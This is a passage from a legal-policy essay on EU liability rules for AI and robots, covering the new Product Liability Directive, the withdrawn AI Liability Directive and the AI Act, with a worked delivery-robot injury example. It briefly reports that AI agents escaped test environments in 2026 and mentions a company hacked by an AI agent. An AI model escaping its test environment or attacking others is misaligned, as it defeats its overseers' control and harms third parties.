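Parliament kept much of what had surrounded option (f). Its draft law made insurance compulsory and capped the liability of every operator of a listed system. In 2017, limited liability had been an option for people who paid into a fund or jointly insured the robot. Parliament also suggested investigating whether insurance could be linked "to the product and not to the responsible person", which comes close to the registered robot with its own fund. The cap gave the operator's strict liability the same weakness that the experts of 2019 had criticised in the electronic person.

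### The case that Parliament was wrong

Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020), in *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, argued that Parliament had analysed the problems well but shied away from the solution. They wrote that all three resolutions refused legal personality, but later in the article they counted two. Two is more accurate, given García del Blanco's report.

They argue mainly that legal personality would increase liability. An AI system reaches its users through a chain of developers, deployers and licensing agreements in several countries, and an ordinary person cannot find out who in that chain is responsible without expensive lawyers and engineers. If the system itself were a legal person, the victim would face one identifiable, local defendant. They also expect more flexibility, because tax law, employment law and every other field could have its own rules for the new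 "digital person", as each has for companies.

They also rejected Parliament's other reasons. They argued that companies are legal persons despite having no human conscience, so lacking one does not rule out legal personhood for AI. This is correct, but it does not address Parliament's argument about human control of risk. On intellectual property, they replied that protectionism has never protected its beneficiaries in the long run, citing Europe's former telecommunications monopolies.

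The best reply to their main argument is in the draft regulation. Parliament expected that the operator would often be the victim's "first visible contact point", and joint liability means that the victim need not understand the rest of the chain. The pedestrian can sue the company that runs the robot, and that company must carry insurance if the robot is listed. An electronic person would be equally easy to name, but somebody would still have to fund it. The argument is stronger for software that affects someone through a long chain of foreign companies the victim can't see, but a law can still require a local representative. Parliament wanted producers to appoint one in the EU, though only to answer requests from operators.

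Papakonstantinou and de Hert also conceded that companies could use legal personality to escape liability, perhaps with self-driving cars, and that it should perhaps not be available in such cases. This greatly weakens their case for granting it to delivery robots, which raise the same problem. They suggested testing the idea in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with provisional rules.

Parliament again had to wait for the Commission. Agence Europe's *Parliament supports a mandatory liability regime for high-risk artificial intelligence systems* reported that the justice commissioner, Didier Reynders, had confirmed on 14 October 2020 that the Commission intended to legislate on AI as early as 2021. The Commission published its liability proposals in 2022.

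## What became law and what was withdrawn

On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives on liability. One revised the 1985 product liability rules and became law in 2024. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove claims against careless companies, but the Commission withdrew it in October 2025. In 2024 the EU also adopted the AI Act, a regulation on the safety of AI that the Commission had proposed in April 2021. All three texts place duties on people, companies and public bodies, and none would make a robot liable.

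### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. Products marketed before then stay under the 1985 directive. The original text covered only products marketed "after 9 December 2026", which left those marketed on that day under neither directive. The EU has since corrected the date, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a review of progress in the member states by the law firm Reed Smith.

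Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. Only natural persons count as victims, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the claim. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data, but not discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss. Member states may not cap compensation, so the directive is closer to Parliament's 2017 demand on damages than Parliament's own 2020 draft was.

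In 2017, Parliament had worried about robots that are safe when sold but later learn dangerous behaviour. Under the new directive, a manufacturer can still defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the cause lies in software, updates or missing safety updates within its control. A manufacturer that can send updates still has that control. In a recital, the EU legislators added that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. This comes close to strict liability for everything a robot learns. But recitals are not binding, and the article on defects lists the ability to learn as only one of nine circumstances for a court to consider.

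The victim must still prove her damage, the defect and the causal link. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the manufacturer to present that evidence in an understandable form if it considers the cost to the manufacturer proportionate. This partly answers Bertolini and Episcopo's objection about raw data.

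The court presumes a defect in three situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction, such as a glass bottle exploding in normal use.

If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because the victim would have to explain how an AI system works internally, she need only show that a defect or causal link is likely for it to be presumed. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions. The 2019 experts had wanted to reverse the burden of proof in such cases, but the legislators expressly avoided this.

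They also kept the development risk defence for undiscoverable defects, which the experts had wanted to abolish. The test now also covers scientific knowledge from the period when the manufacturer still controlled the product. The maker of a learning robot could argue that nobody could have foreseen what the robot would teach itself. A victim could answer that the general danger of such learning was well known, and that the defect lay in selling a robot without safeguards against it. The directive does not settle this dispute. Member states may keep existing exceptions to the defence and add new ones for specific types of product. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

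Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three that had done so: Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia. Another twelve had published drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Some have made progress since. Austria put a draft out for consultation, but Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, found that its government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. Such delays matter to victims because a person normally cannot rely directly on a directive in a claim against a company. An Austrian court would have to apply the old national law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. The regulation Parliament wanted in 2020 would have avoided this problem because it would have applied directly in every member state.

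### How the AI Liability Directive would have worked

Victims can use the product liability rules only against manufacturers and others in the supply chain. Claims against a careless company that merely uses a robot depend on national fault-based liability rules. The AI Liability Directive would have left those national rules in place but changed how victims prove their case.

The first change would have let a court order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence, even before the victim sued, if the claim was plausible. If the provider or user disobeyed, the court would have presumed that they had breached their duty of care.

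The second change would have made causation easier to prove. Suppose a delivery company carelessly skips a safety update and its robot later swerves into someone. Under ordinary rules, the victim may have to prove that the missing update made the robot swerve, which might require a detailed analysis of its software. Under the proposal, she would have had to show that the company breached a duty meant to prevent such accidents, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the robot's behaviour, and that this behaviour injured her. The court would then have presumed that the breach caused the behaviour. The company could have rebutted this, perhaps by showing that the update concerned an unrelated function. For AI that was not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

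Parliament had asked for strict liability for the operators of high-risk systems. The Commission instead planned to ease the burden of proof first and to review, five years after the directive took effect in national law, whether some operators needed strict liability and insurance. It wanted to consider the effect on AI uptake, especially for small companies.

Andrea Bertolini concluded in a 2025 study for the European Parliament that the proposal "radically departed" from the advice of all the experts the Commission and Parliament had heard. This is too strong, because the experts of 2019 had also recommended easing the burden of proof. But they had wanted this in addition to strict liability for operators, and the Commission proposed only the eased burden of proof, the weaker of the two measures.

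In *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Cristina Frattone saw the disclosure rules as a step forward but found serious loopholes. A victim might struggle to make her claim plausible without the documents she was asking for. The proposal did not define fault. A recital excluded harm from a human decision based on an AI system's advice, although people often follow such advice without checking it. Frattone thought courts might have closed this last gap by interpretation.

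### Who ended the proposal

Parliament suspended its work on the proposal until it had adopted the AI Act. In September 2024 its research service published an impact study that recommended covering general-purpose AI and other software, considering a mixture of fault-based and strict liability, and turning the directive into a regulation. But political support for the proposal was weakening. According to Stieffatre, in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, Axel Voss, now rapporteur for this file too, defended the directive as a way to bring together 27 national liability laws, but said members would consider dropping it if it added no value.

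On 11 February 2025 the Commission said in its annual work programme that it intended to withdraw the proposed AI liability directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". On 20 May Parliament's Internal Market Committee rejected the text by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October.

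Some MEPs blamed the United States for the withdrawal. Vice President JD Vance had criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris at the time of the announcement. Euronews (2025) reported that Tiemo Wölken, a German Socialist, linked the withdrawal to a meeting at the summit between Vance and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Wölken had asked for the Commission's documents on the decision, received no answer, and sued. The timing is consistent with US influence, but does not show that the Commission would otherwise have kept the proposal.

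There is better evidence of resistance within Europe. More than two years after the proposal, the Council had held only preliminary discussions in a working party, according to the European Parliament's tracking page for the file, *AI liability directive*. Soares (2026) reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament in October 2026 of "a big reluctance by the Council". Síkela was defending the Commission's decision, so his account is not impartial, and Poland, which chaired the Council in early 2025, had wanted to continue. But the proposal could not have become law without a majority in the Council, and the internal market committee's vote suggests that it might have failed in Parliament as well. American pressure may have affected when the Commission gave up, but resistance within Europe is enough to explain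 why it did.

Parliament could have asked the Court of Justice to annul the withdrawal. The European Parliament's *Minutes* (2025) record that on 3 December the Legal Affairs Committee recommended against this by 20 votes to 2, with one abstention. *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the centre-right firmly opposed suing, while progressive members gave up the case to avoid harming another lawsuit, so the vote does not show that all 20 approved of the withdrawal.

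### Whether the EU needs a replacement

Bertolini's study, published between the announcement and the formal withdrawal, compared four options. Bertolini argued that adopting the proposal unchanged would be worse than withdrawing it, because courts would keep using more familiar national rules and the directive would make a better law harder to pass. Bertolini preferred strict liability for high-risk AI, and ranked a fault-based rule limited to high-risk systems second. Under strict liability, victims would sue a single operator, who would insure the risk and could recover money from others in the supply chain.

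The study makes a good case against the proposal, but its case for withdrawal depends on a better law following, and the Commission has not proposed one. The EU has therefore ended up with an option that the study also rejected, because member states would develop their own rules, as Germany already has for automated driving. Frattone also objects that the study's preferred option could be disproportionate for non-experts, because it would impose strict liability on everyone who uses a high-risk system. She suggests that rules for particular sectors may be more feasible.

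Support for a replacement grew in 2026 after AI agents escaped from test environments. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) described a debate on 22 October in which Socialists and Greens demanded a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted it to also cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act.

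Kokalari's answer does not address compensation. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, told Tech Policy Press that fines may punish a company without compensating its victims. The Product Liability Directive also has gaps. Only natural persons can claim under it, so a company hacked by an AI agent cannot. The developer can also escape liability by proving that it had not placed the AI on the market or put it into service, as it might argue about a model it was still testing. The withdrawn directive would have helped in such cases only if somebody had been at fault.

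### The AI Act and the requests of 2017

The AI Act sets out what companies must do before and while they sell or use AI. Its main duties fall on providers, who develop a system or have it developed and market it under their own name, and on deployers, who use it professionally. The act bans some practices and applies its strictest remaining rules to high-risk systems, whose providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and have the system assessed for compliance. A person harmed by AI can complain to an authority, but the act gives them no right to damages.

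Several of its provisions resemble what Parliament requested in 2017:

| Request of 2017 | Nearest provision of the AI Act | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| European Agency for Robotics and Artificial Intelligence | AI Office | Part of the Commission, with powers mainly over general-purpose AI |
| EU register of certain categories of robot | EU database of high-risk AI systems | No link to a fund that pays victims |
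| "Black box" recording every transaction and the logic behind decisions | Automatic logs in high-risk systems | Covers relevant events, but not necessarily the logic behind a decision |
| Kill switches, in a voluntary licence for designers | Human oversight, including a way to stop the system | Binding, but only for high-risk systems |
| Compulsory insurance and a compensation fund | None | |

These similarities do not prove that the 2017 resolution influenced the act. The explanatory memorandum to the Commission's 2021 proposal begins its account of Parliament's work on AI with the resolutions of October 2020. The final act refers to Parliament's 2020 resolution on ethics and to the High-Level Group's guidelines. The ethics resolution had taken over parts of the 2017 programme, so some indirect influence is plausible. But in 2017 Parliament mainly asked for liability rules, with voluntary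 codes alongside them. Bertolini's study points out that the EU reversed this order by making the safety duties binding and postponing a general liability law.

The AI Act applies in stages. Its bans have applied since February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026, as Risto Uuk of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute explained in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). New transparency rules took effect the same day, according to *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026). Most duties for high-risk systems were also due then, but amendments that Parliament approved in June 2026 delayed them. The Commission had proposed December 2027 as the latest date for uses listed in the act, such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI in regulated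 products.

The delay also affects compensation. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes a product is defective if it lacks a logging function that the law requires. Until the AI Act's logging duty applies, a victim cannot use a breach of that duty to trigger this presumption.

### The pedestrian's claim under the law in force

If the delivery robot reached the market after the new directive took effect, in a country that has written it into national law, the pedestrian would sue the manufacturer for her €3 million. She could ask for the robot's logs and software records, if they exist, and argue that driving into someone on a pavement is an obvious malfunction. If the court disagreed, she could try to show that a defect was likely and that the robot's technical complexity made full proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer that still sent updates could not avoid liability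 by arguing that the robot was not defective when sold and learned the behaviour later.

If she won, the manufacturer would owe her the full €3 million, and would probably pass the cost of insuring against such claims on to its customers. Under the strict liability rules in Parliament's 2020 draft, she could have received at most €2 million. But her claim under the new directive is less certain to succeed, because the manufacturer could rebut the presumption of a defect or rely on the development risk defence. The directive does not make insurance compulsory, so even a successful claim could be worth little if the manufacturer is bankrupt and uninsured. Member states can choose to set up compensation schemes for such cases. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue the importer.

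The delivery company would not be liable to her under the directive just for operating the robot. It would be liable if it built the robot for its own use, and possibly if it put its own brand on the robot and so presented itself as the manufacturer. Otherwise she would have to claim under national law, and where that law requires fault, her claim would fail because nobody can show that the company was careless.

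The withdrawn directive would probably not have changed this result. If the robot counted as high-risk, the directive might have given her access to the delivery company's records, which might have revealed a missed update or poor monitoring. The presumption of causation could then have helped her win. But if the company had done everything properly, she would still have had no claim against it.
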